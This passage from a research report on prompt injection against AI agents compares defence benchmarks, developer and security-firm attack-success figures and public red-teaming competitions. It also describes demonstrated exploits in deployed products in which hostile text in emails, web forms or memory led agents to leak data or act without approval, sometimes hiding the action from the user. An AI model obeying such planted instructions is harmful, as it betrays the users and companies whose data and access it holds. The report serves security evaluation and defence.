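AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues' benchmark, did include external checks. It tests ten defences and five models against an attacker that can't see the defence and so knows much less than the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' study. The attacker revises its planted text for six rounds. The main test uses 389 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. Ma and colleagues left out the workspace setting because agents often completed neither task there.

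The table shows part of the results. DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from text. DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance and uses a language model to judge departures from the plan. ROPE traces the source of each sensitive argument.

| Defence | Fixed attack, GPT-4o-mini | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | AutoDojo, worst of five models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
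| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |

PIGuard's results show most clearly how testing with fixed attacks can overstate a defence's strength. It blocked every fixed attack on all five models, but more than a quarter of adaptive attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. The size of the increase depends a good deal on the model PIGuard is protecting. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted nearly all of the attacks without any defence, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard only 0.8% of the time.

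PIGuard also failed more often when requests were vague. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks got past it in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever some content asked, compared with 17.3% where the request spelled everything out. The vague group contains only 24 attack cases, so the 54.2% figure is uncertain, but the difference is in the same direction as in the benchmark's results without defences. When the user lets a document decide what the agent should do, a hostile entry in that document can look like ordinary data, and a filter trained to find commands has little to detect.

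Progent, ROPE and CaMeL did much better. At worst, attacks on CaMeL succeeded in seven of 389 cases, all in the travel setting, where the fixed attack succeeded just as often. Of the external checks, DRIFT weakened the most when attackers adapted. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the language model that DRIFT consults while the agent is running, which an attacker can try to persuade much as they would a filter. An attacker cannot do this to a check on where an argument came from, provided the check's policy is right.

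Some of the AutoDojo figures are lower than those for the fixed attack. This is possible because Ma and colleagues did not let the adaptive attacker reuse the old text, as they wanted to measure what new texts add. An attacker free to use either would succeed against Progent on GPT-4o-mini at least 8.2% of the time. The results for Progent and DRIFT may also be too low because, to save money, the researchers developed their attacks against versions with a cheaper helper model, then measured them against versions using GPT-4o. An attacker who practised on the GPT-4o versions might do better.

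More effort would also help the attacker, though perhaps not much. Against PIGuard, the attacker's success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. These results come from an attacker with a small budget, so they don't show how well CaMeL would withstand a team like Nasr and colleagues.

### An outside test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues, at the company LaunchSafe, aimed an attack at one external check, Progent. They tried to get the language model that updates Progent's policy to approve a harmful call by making the call look like a legitimate part of the work.

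The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also generated Progent's policies. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the experiment three times.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
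| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up against adaptive attacks in outside testing. The attack success rate was in the same range as its designers had reported for adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

Still, this evidence is weak. The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise meant for the policy model made the text less persuasive to the agent. If so, the low figure partly reflects a poor attack. They tried only one hand-written template. The workspace results don't test Progent, because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defence. Excluding workspace, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. LaunchSafe is independent of Progent's designers, but it builds its own products on the same principle and so has some stake in the result.

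*guardscope* (2026) calls this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, but that overlooks AutoDojo's results for Progent and CaMeL, and *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) has since added another test. MetaPI turns existing benchmarks of ordinary agent work into tests of prompt injection. In November it was used to test MELON, CaMeL, DRIFT and Meta SecAlign on personal assistants, customer service agents and command-line agents, with an attacker allowed to know how the defence worked. No defence combined strong security with strong utility across these settings. A system can fall short by blocking too much legitimate work as well as by letting attacks through, so this result is less damaging for an external check than it may sound.

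MetaPI also has a stricter definition of an attack. A biller is entitled to state the amount on a bill, so a changed amount on the biller's own invoice is not an injection, even if it costs the user money. The same change is an injection if an unrelated email causes it. Similarly, a job applicant may describe their qualifications in a CV but may not tell the agent to hire them. Benchmarks that ignore this distinction can count an agent as hijacked when it relied on information from a source entitled to provide it.

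### Newer models and stronger attackers

Models have improved since most of these tests, and old attacks now often fail. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the early static attacks no longer worked well against the leading models. By autumn 2026, attacks that people had written for a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

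The Google DeepMind researchers then tested whether the problem was solved. They built 100 new scenarios and had a group of cooperating AI agents attack the models. The strongest attackers reliably got models, including some that had looked robust on public benchmarks, to follow instructions in tool results. Every model tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. If that pattern continues, the same defence could perform worse next year than it does this year.

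Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios make attacks easier in one respect, because the attacker's goal was a random, usually harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as logging somebody's vital signs during a request about tutoring. They chose such goals to test whether a model takes account of where an instruction comes from, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that follows these instructions might still refuse a more harmful one, such as forwarding the user's inbox. The researchers had also switched off Gemini's external safeguards, so the results describe the models and not Google's products.

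Attackers face practical obstacles too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that automated attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, and that attacks developed on GPT-5 itself succeeded about 5% of the time. Transferring an attack between models seems much harder than transferring it between kinds of task, which CAISI did easily. As Anthropic has argued, real attackers can seldom practise on their exact target, but anyone who can open an account with the same service can usually practise on something close to it.

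### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A stranger can email the mail assistant every day for months at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The success rate of attacks can be much higher when attackers try repeatedly than when they try once. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Narisetty and colleagues describe these as results for coding, but Anthropic's system card places them under general tool use. The attacks came from a pool that people had written in a public contest, so the rise comes from repetition and variety, without any attacker studying the model.

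With $p=0.047$, the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The ten-attempt figure is close to the measured one. The hundred-attempt figure is much too high, and the probable explanation is that scenarios differ. Suppose attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest:

| Attempts | Measured | All scenarios equally vulnerable | 63% vulnerable, the rest immune |
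| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The invented mixture fits almost perfectly. Other mixtures would also fit, and the measurements can't show that any scenario is truly immune. Some of the gap could also arise because the attacks in the pool resemble one another, so that a scenario which defeats one tends to defeat the next. But differences between scenarios always push the result in this direction. If $p_i$ is the success rate in scenario $i$ and the bar means an average over scenarios, then

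$$\overline{1-(1-p_i)^k}\;\le\;1-(1-\overline{p})^k,$$

because further successes in a scenario that has already fallen add nothing to the total.

The coding results for Opus 4.5 show an even wider gap between measured and expected success rates. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, also from Gray Swan, that could refine its attack over 200 attempts. When the model used extended thinking, reasoning at length before acting, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% after one attempt to 10.0% after 200. Equal and independent attempts would have given about 45%. In CAISI's experiment, 25 attempts raised the average success rate over five goals from 57% to 80%, whereas equal and independent attempts would have raised it to nearly 100%.

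In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li provide more direct evidence that weaknesses cluster. They tested three leading models in 21 scenarios against attackers that could see the model's earlier replies. First attempts succeeded at most 1% of the time, and 15 rounds raised this to between 8.3% and 19.0%, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar averages, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. These two figures rest on few runs, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure (36% to 80%) is far above Opus's average.

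An average attack success rate can therefore lead someone running an agent to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Repeated attempts may never succeed against a well-protected task but may succeed within a day against a weak one. The single-attempt average is the right figure for estimating how many of a million varied users one malicious message would compromise. It is a poor guide to the risk for one user whom an attacker is determined to reach, because that risk depends on how well the agent resists repeated attacks on that user's own kind of task.

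### A test that could settle the question

Researchers now have good evidence that static tests overstate how well filters and training work on their own. They still disagree about external checks. AutoDojo suggests that these checks resist an attacker with limited resources, and Narisetty and colleagues add one small result for Progent. Nobody has yet attacked several of these checks with as much effort as Nasr and colleagues used to break 12 other defences.

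Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which outsiders use the same tasks to test every external check they can obtain, with attackers who know the policy and can improve their attempts. Some attacks should use only actions the policy permits, since a check on forbidden actions can't stop those, and others should target the person who approves exceptions. The testers would report utility, delay and the number of questions put to the user alongside attack success, because a monitor could otherwise score perfectly by refusing everything.

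The earlier results suggest some additions to the test. It should use policies and labels set before the attackers start, because Costa and colleagues knew where AgentDojo's attacks would appear when they labelled data for FIDES. It should include strong models as well as small ones, because an agent that is too incompetent to carry out an attack can look secure. It should also include human attackers, who succeeded in scenarios where Nasr and colleagues' automated search failed. Finally, it should give results for each scenario after one attempt and after many.

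AutoDojo and MetaPI already supply much of the software for a test with adaptive attackers. If CaMeL, FIDES and Progent kept attack success near zero in that test, it would be good evidence that checking actions is a more robust defence than recognising hostile text. It wouldn't be proof, because an attack that wasn't tried might succeed. If attack success rose towards 90%, their designers would have made the same mistake as the designers of earlier filters.

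## Do developers' and security firms' figures agree with independent evaluations?

Figures from developers and security firms agree fairly well with independent evaluations about which models are weakest, and both show that newer models are harder to attack. The reported attack success rates differ, sometimes by a factor of five for the same model, mostly because the evaluations measure different things. Published rates for Claude Opus 5 range from zero to about a third, and all of them could be correct.

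There is also less independent evidence than one might expect from the number of reports. Developers helped design, sponsor or write up much of the outside testing, and much of the rest comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they measure.

### Anthropic's figures by surface

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms the model's two best-looking results, but they are for different systems. The 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark is for the bare model, and the zero across the browser test's 129 scenarios is for the model with auto mode switched on.

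The card compares four models on four tests. In the first three columns below, each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards, then the share with them. The last column gives the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, without safeguards. All results are for models using extended thinking.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Gray Swan's benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
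| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 7.14%, 5.11% | 31.5%, 0.08% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 0.41% | 0.82%, 0.46% | 29.7%, 0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 0.09% | 2.25%, 1.46% | 0.93%, 0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 0.54%, 0.25% | 3.70%, 0% | 2.0% |

Opus 5 beats Opus 4.8 in every column, as Anthropic claims, but the ranking of the four models changes from column to column. Sonnet 5 did best in the browser and worst on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Mythos 5 came second on the benchmark and let through almost 30% of browser attacks. Benchmark scores were therefore a poor guide here to choosing a model for a browser agent, at least one run without safeguards.

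Attack success rates also depend on the model's settings. Extended thinking cut attack success against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. The card contains no explanation for the difference.

The attacker's training also differed between the tests. In the computer-use test, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, was trained directly on the test cases. In the coding test, it was trained against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used the resulting attacks on the new ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that earlier set, the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% overstates the improvement, because only the older model faced an attacker trained against it.

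The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of them. If those 14 were a random sample of real tasks, the true share of vulnerable tasks could be anywhere from almost zero to about a third. The browser test has 129 scenarios, but even zero successes would be compatible with a true share of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic chose the browser scenarios so that the model always saw the attack, which makes them harder than ordinary browsing, but the attacker got only ten attempts at each.

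Results for Opus 4.6 in February may be comparable with those for the newest models on computer use, but not elsewhere. The 78.6% that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 on computer use matches 11 of 14 scenarios, which suggests that the later models were tested on the same set of tasks. The count then fell to seven for Opus 4.8 and one for Opus 5, though the attacker may have changed in the meantime. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score, and the replacement has different scenarios. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the replacement.

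According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released on 9 November are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Test results for one may therefore not apply to the other. Anthropic applied Mythos 5's results to Fable 5 when it released the previous generation, but a security firm's test of Fable 5 suggests that the model's extra filter strongly affected its responses to attacks.

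### OpenAI and Google

According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect attacks was therefore 2.87%, nearly 300 times the 0.01% rate for direct attacks. Only the indirect rate matters much for the mail assistant.

*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a post by the German IT company ctsd, reports the same 99.99% for the larger GPT-6 Astra on direct attacks. It gives a failure rate of 8.5% on indirect attacks, against 4.8% for Opus 5. The 4.8% figure matches none of the rates Anthropic published for Opus 5, so it must come from a different test.

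OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and outside evidence supports this. On *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard run by the security firm PromptArmor, attacks succeed 33.3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. The gap is far larger than the margins of error.

A system card may list respected outside testers even if none of them checked its prompt injection results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research with alignment evaluations in its section headings. The heading of its prompt injection section, which is about two pages long, doesn't credit an outside tester.

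Google's Gemini 4 models lead PromptArmor's table, at 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Carbon, a claim that promotes the benchmark but also reflects well on the model.

### Why the figures don't line up

The table shows the published tests of a single model, Opus 5.

| Test | Surface | Safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Does the attacker adapt? | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
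| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Tools, coding and computer use | Off | Up to 15 | No, the attacks come from a fixed set of 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Shade, coding | Code repository | Off | 200 | Yes, but on earlier models | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| Shade, computer use | Desktop | Off | 200 | Yes | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Anthropic's browser test | Browser | Off | 10 | Yes | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) |
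| Anthropic's browser test | Browser | On | 10 | Yes | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| PromptArmor | Office tasks | Not given on the leaderboard | 5 | No, PromptArmor generates the attacks in advance | 10.0%, in one unit or the other | |

The two Shade tests compare differently depending on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. By attempt, the success rates for coding and computer use are nearly equal, at 0.56% and 0.54%. By scenario, the share with at least one successful attack is more than four times as high in coding. The roughly 45 successes in coding were spread over 13 scenarios, while all 15 or so in computer use came from one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. An operator could perhaps fix or avoid one weak task, but 13 weak tasks out of 40 would be harder to deal with, even though the success rate per attempt is almost the same.

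PromptArmor's leaderboard labels its results "k=5", which could mean five independent runs or at least one success in five. Every percentage on the leaderboard equals a whole number of successes out of 210, so the firm may have run 42 cases five times each and averaged over runs, or it may have run 210 cases and counted each one with at least one success. If it averaged over runs, its 10.0% should be compared with Gray Swan's 0.2%. Otherwise, Gray Swan's 2.0% is the closer comparison.

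OpenAI's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol raises the same problem. If it is the failure rate for one attempt, the comparable figure for Opus 5 is 0.2%, not 2.0%. The number of attempts can change the result greatly. In Anthropic's run of Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with 15.

Testers also define a successful attack differently. In Gray Swan's public competition, most attacks counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user. Google DeepMind's attacking agents mostly tried to trigger harmless tool calls, so the success rate in one test doesn't predict the rate in the other.

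### The Gray Swan competitions

The largest recent body of outside evidence comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

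In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent read outside content controlled by the participant while doing an ordinary task. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as mail or shopping, 15 involved code repositories and eight involved a graphical desktop. In one, a user asked for urgent emails, and the participant's goal was to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model then judged whether the agent's final answer concealed that action.

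That second condition, concealment, lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the condition, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, under a quarter met it, so the model probably did what the attacker wanted in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more useful to readers who care more about the harm, such as a deleted file, than about whether the model concealed it.

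The competition's ranking of models is believable because participants saw the models under random false names, so they couldn't favour or target a particular company. Most models also faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the models' order stayed much the same throughout. The absolute rates are less trustworthy, because some conditions tended to raise them and others to lower them. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages real attackers seldom have. But each attack had to succeed in a single turn, most models ran without extended thinking, and many attempts came from people who were still learning.

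Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. Their confidence intervals also call for caution. The interval for scenarios with tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, would be right if the 272,000 attempts were independent. But a small group of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, and some reused a good template many times. Five families of near-identical attacks worked across several models, and four people wrote all the attacks in four of those families.

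Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) that counted towards the final results, although only one attempt in 200 worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario they were tested on.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. So a test that mainly uses attacks developed against weak models will make a strong model look more secure than it is. The benchmark in Anthropic's card avoids this by keeping only attacks that worked on many models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on that benchmark isn't comparable with the rest, because it was one of the models participants attacked while writing those attacks.

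An earlier Gray Swan competition, which Zou and colleagues described in 2025, was bigger, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Both competitions led to the conclusion that a model's family and training predict its resistance better than its general ability does. In the later one, the correlation between attack success and scores on a test of graduate-level science was −0.31, which chance alone could easily produce with 13 models.

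### Degrees of independence

People often sort evaluations into internal and independent ones, but most of the evidence about prompt injection falls somewhere in between.

| Evidence | Who designs it | Who runs and publishes it | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's browser test | Anthropic, with professional attackers | Anthropic | The developer controls every step |
| Shade tests | Gray Swan supplies the attacker | Anthropic | The developer controls the settings and the reporting |
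| A developer's bug bounty | The developer sets the rules, outsiders attack | The developer | The developer decides what counts and what to publish |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, as quoted in Anthropic's card | Gray Swan, the UK and US institutes, and developers | Anthropic | Developers helped to build the test |
| Gray Swan's competition | Gray Swan, the UK institute and developers | Gray Swan, with co-authors from developers and both institutes | Developers sponsored it and helped to write it up |
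| PromptArmor and Reco | The firm | The firm | The firm sells protection |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek | CAISI | CAISI | A US government body compares US models with Chinese ones |

People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the competition's paper, as did people from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong. Meta's SecAlign model did poorly, and OpenAI staff co-wrote a paper that ranked Anthropic first. Developers with competing interests may even keep one another honest. But they all have an interest in scenarios that their models can more or less handle, and no independent party chose the final set alone.

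Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on open models, so that the developer can improve its defences. A later model may therefore have been trained on attacks that closely resemble those in the next test. Anthropic states that its models never see the 129 browser scenarios during training, but it gives no such assurance in its description of Gray Swan's benchmark. The benchmark's 28 new scenarios reduce the problem, but an attack template can work in many scenarios, and so can a defence against it.

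A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for successful attacks, falls between internal and independent testing. The attackers' financial incentive to succeed is a major strength, but the company still picks the target and the rules. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a live bounty on what was then its newest model. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card was published in July, so people could start using the model before those results existed.

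CAISI comes closest to an independent evaluator with no product to sell. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that agents running on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on the US models it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as a rival in AI, so confirmation from another source would be useful. DeepSeek V3.1's results in the Gray Swan competition provide some support, as does PromptArmor's leaderboard, where attacks on two newer DeepSeek models succeeded about half the time. But the two worst models on that leaderboard, with attack success rates of 72.9% and 91.4%, are both American, which suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security.

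Independent testers are also slower than developers. OpenAI published cards for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 7 October, and GPT-6.2 on 17 November, all in less than 11 weeks. PromptArmor's leaderboard includes GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan intends to update its competition every quarter, so it would still be a model or two behind.

### Firms that sell protection

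Developers benefit from low attack success rates and security firms from high ones. PromptArmor, a security firm, promotes its benchmark as having the leading success rates against every provider's best models, and argues that other benchmarks understate the danger because they use simple scenarios and outdated attacks. Its method does have strengths. The benchmark plants attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, bases them on attack chains that PromptArmor's researchers have found in the wild, and uses software rather than a language model to verify the results.

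The differences at the top of the leaderboard are mostly too small to rely on. GPT-6 Astra, at 7.6% plus or minus 3.8 points, and Claude Fable 5.2, at 10.0% plus or minus 4.2, could easily rank in the opposite order. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 is probably real. All the models ran at medium effort, so a developer could fairly object that its customers use a different setting.

Reco's results for Claude Fable 5 were more favorable than might be expected from a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents inside companies. In *Inside Claude Fable 5* (Alfasi, 2026), Reco placed each model in ten realistic business agents and attacked it through the user's message, tool output and stored memory. Claude Fable 5 received a risk score of 0.044, the second lowest after Opus 4.8 at 0.036. GPT-5.5 scored 0.190 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.231.

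Reco's post discloses more than most marketing does, and enough to show some problems. Reco describes testing 10 agents on 99 scenarios through three channels, which would make 2,970 evaluations, but reports only 431. Presumably most combinations didn't apply, though Reco doesn't explain which ones it ran. The scores for individual agents don't fit the overall score either. Two of the ten agents scored 0.42 and 0.23, so a plain average over all ten would be at least 0.065. Reco may have used a different scale for them or run fewer tests on them.

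The judging worries me more, though only a little, because the blog post is about a model that has since been replaced twice.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded every response, and the three safest models in the comparison were all Claude models. The ranking may well be right, since Gray Swan's results also favour Claude, but using a grader from another model family would have been an easy way to check it. Reco also rechecked each of Fable 5's bad results against the scenario's written criteria. Rechecking only the bad results can remove false alarms but can't find attacks that the grader missed, so it can only lower the score. Reco mentions no such review for the other models in its post.

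Fable 5 got its low score by returning an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Alfasi attributes the empty responses to a filter around the model. An empty response counts as safe because it leaks nothing, even if the user's task is left undone. The software calling the model received no error, so a company's security staff could not tell a blocked attack from a dropped task. Reco sells a remedy for poor visibility, which is a reason to read the complaint critically, but anyone with access to the model can check it.

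Reco also tested hostile text in the agent's memory, which Anthropic's card leaves out. Anthropic defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in a tool's results, and its four tests follow that definition. In Reco's test, Fable 5 resisted almost all attacks through tool output but did worst when the hostile text was in its memory. In the example that Reco published, a note planted in a sales record led the agent to look up an unrelated company's deals. The lookup was unauthorised, although the example doesn't show any data reaching an outsider.

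Neither firm's test covers its own product. Reco's post recommends the company's monitoring service but gives no measurement of how many attacks it would catch, and PromptArmor's leaderboard rates only models. The evidence on commercial filters is better, but discouraging. Nasr and colleagues broke Protect AI's filter and Google's Model Armor, among other defences.

### Where the sources agree and clash

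Developers and outside evaluators agree that models' resistance to attack has improved quickly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims of improvement across successive models are consistent with PromptArmor's results, and outside tests show the same trend for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the Gray Swan competition. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. About a year later, the Gemini 4 models top PromptArmor's leaderboard.

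They also agree that Opus 5 resists injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not on the size of the gap. When Anthropic ran Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to fail within 15 attempts. On PromptArmor's benchmark, it failed a little over three times as often. PromptArmor has no stake in either model, which could explain its smaller ratio, but the difference in tasks could explain it equally well. Safeguards did not give Claude an advantage in Anthropic's test, since Anthropic ran Claude without any and ran the other models through public services that may have had some.

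Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are harder to rank. Opus 5 did better in ctsd's figures, at 4.8% against 8.5%, but worse in PromptArmor's, at 10.0% against 7.6%. PromptArmor's margins of error are wide enough that either model could be the safer one, and nobody has yet shown which is.

Developers' low attack success rates differ most from the results of determined researchers, such as those Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian obtained against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Independent testing of jailbreaks shows a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo raised its success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by continuing its attacks over several turns, and that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent measurement. Developers seem to have reported their own tests honestly, but their low rates are poor predictors of what happens when a capable attacker concentrates on one target.

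### What disclosure would settle

Some of these disputes would end if developers published more details about their tests. For GPT-6 Sol's 97.13%, OpenAI has not published how many attempts each scenario allowed, whether the attacker could adapt, or whether its filters were running. Those details would at least let readers tell whether to compare the figure with Opus 5's 0.2% or its 2.0%. Anthropic's tables for coding, computer use and the browser already give results by attempt and by scenario, with and without safeguards, and other developers could adopt that layout now.

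Results for each scenario would help more than another average. A company that wants an agent to handle invoices needs to know whether the one weak scenario in 14 involved payments. Developers may hesitate to publish this because attackers could use it to choose targets, but they could describe the type of task and the harm without describing the attack. Dziemian and colleagues took roughly this approach. They released their testing software, withheld most of the successful attacks, and offered to run the full benchmark for people who asked.

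Developers should also state whether a model trained on attacks from the same source as the test. Security firms should have someone else grade a sample of their results, including the apparent passes. Firms that sell monitoring should also report the share of attacks their product stops when the attacker knows it is there, which is missing from their figures.

Somebody has to run the same attacks on every company's products, as customers receive them, because disclosure can't make two different tests comparable. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI are in a good position to do this because Gray Swan gave both the full data from its competition. They could keep a set of scenarios that no developer has seen, test each major model when it comes out, and publish the results with safeguards on and off. They would need to add attackers who adapt, and to pay for staff who can keep up with a new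 model every few weeks.

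## How much harm has occurred in deployed products?

Researchers have hijacked agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce, but few people are publicly known to have lost anything this way. The clearest losses of 2026 are the takeover of roughly 20,000 Instagram accounts through a support chatbot and the theft of about $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

Estimates of the harm are often wrong because they treat different kinds of evidence as equal. A researcher's demonstration of a flaw proves that an attack can work on a real product, but not that anyone else has used it. A hostile instruction on a live website proves that somebody is trying to attack agents, though perhaps no agent ever obeyed it. A confirmed loss proves harm, but victims can report only the losses they notice. An accident shows how much damage an agent's permissions allow, but it is not evidence about attackers.

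Even incident records can confuse demonstrated attacks with actual harm. *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Its AI-generated summary describes flaws in AI browsers as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property", but the underlying research, which the security company Zenity presented at a conference in August, was a set of demonstrations.

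### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

In June 2025, the research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. According to Zenity, a crafted email could enter Copilot's context and make it send data out without a click from the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

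Salesforce's Agentforce, which runs agents on a company's customer records, had a similar weakness a year later. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an attacker without a Salesforce account could submit hostile text through the public forms that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an agent later read the enquiry during ordinary work, the text could lead it to look up other customers' names and deal sizes and send them to the attacker. The attack got around a Salesforce filter meant to stop such leaks.

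Salesforce fixed the filter, so data can no longer leave by that route. The agent had the combination of abilities known as the lethal trifecta, and Zenity, which found the flaw, warns that any agent with the same combination is exposed to the same kind of attack. Poireault quotes no statement from Salesforce, so the public account of the flaw is mostly Zenity's.

Several more disclosures came in July 2026. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT Workspace Agents, which companies use to build agents for their staff. If an employee clicked a malicious link, ChatGPT created an attacker-controlled agent with the employee's access and with approvals switched off. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that OpenAI accepted the finding within a day.

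The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome that let another extension in the same browser start one of nine built-in tasks as if the user had requested it. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The user still had to approve the task in the mode that was then the default, but it ran silently in "Act without asking" mode.

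Anthropic had introduced the list of nine tasks in May to fix an earlier flaw that let outside callers give Claude any instruction. It closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under that earlier flaw, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed a second report, about a setting that skips permission checks, saying that only the extension itself could switch the setting on. The Hacker News examined the July release and found both weaknesses still there.

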